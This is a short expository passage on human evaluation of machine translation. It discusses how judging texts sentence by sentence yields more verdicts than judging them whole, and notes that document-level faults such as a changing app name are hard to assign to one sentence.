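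Dividing a long text into pieces makes each judgment easier and produces more of them. Judges give one verdict on an eight-sentence article if they compare it as a whole, and eight if they compare it sentence by sentence. Toral and colleagues and WMT's organizers both compromised by having people judge short pieces with the surrounding text visible. But some faults span several pieces. An annotator who notices that the app's name keeps changing still has to decide which sentence should lose points.
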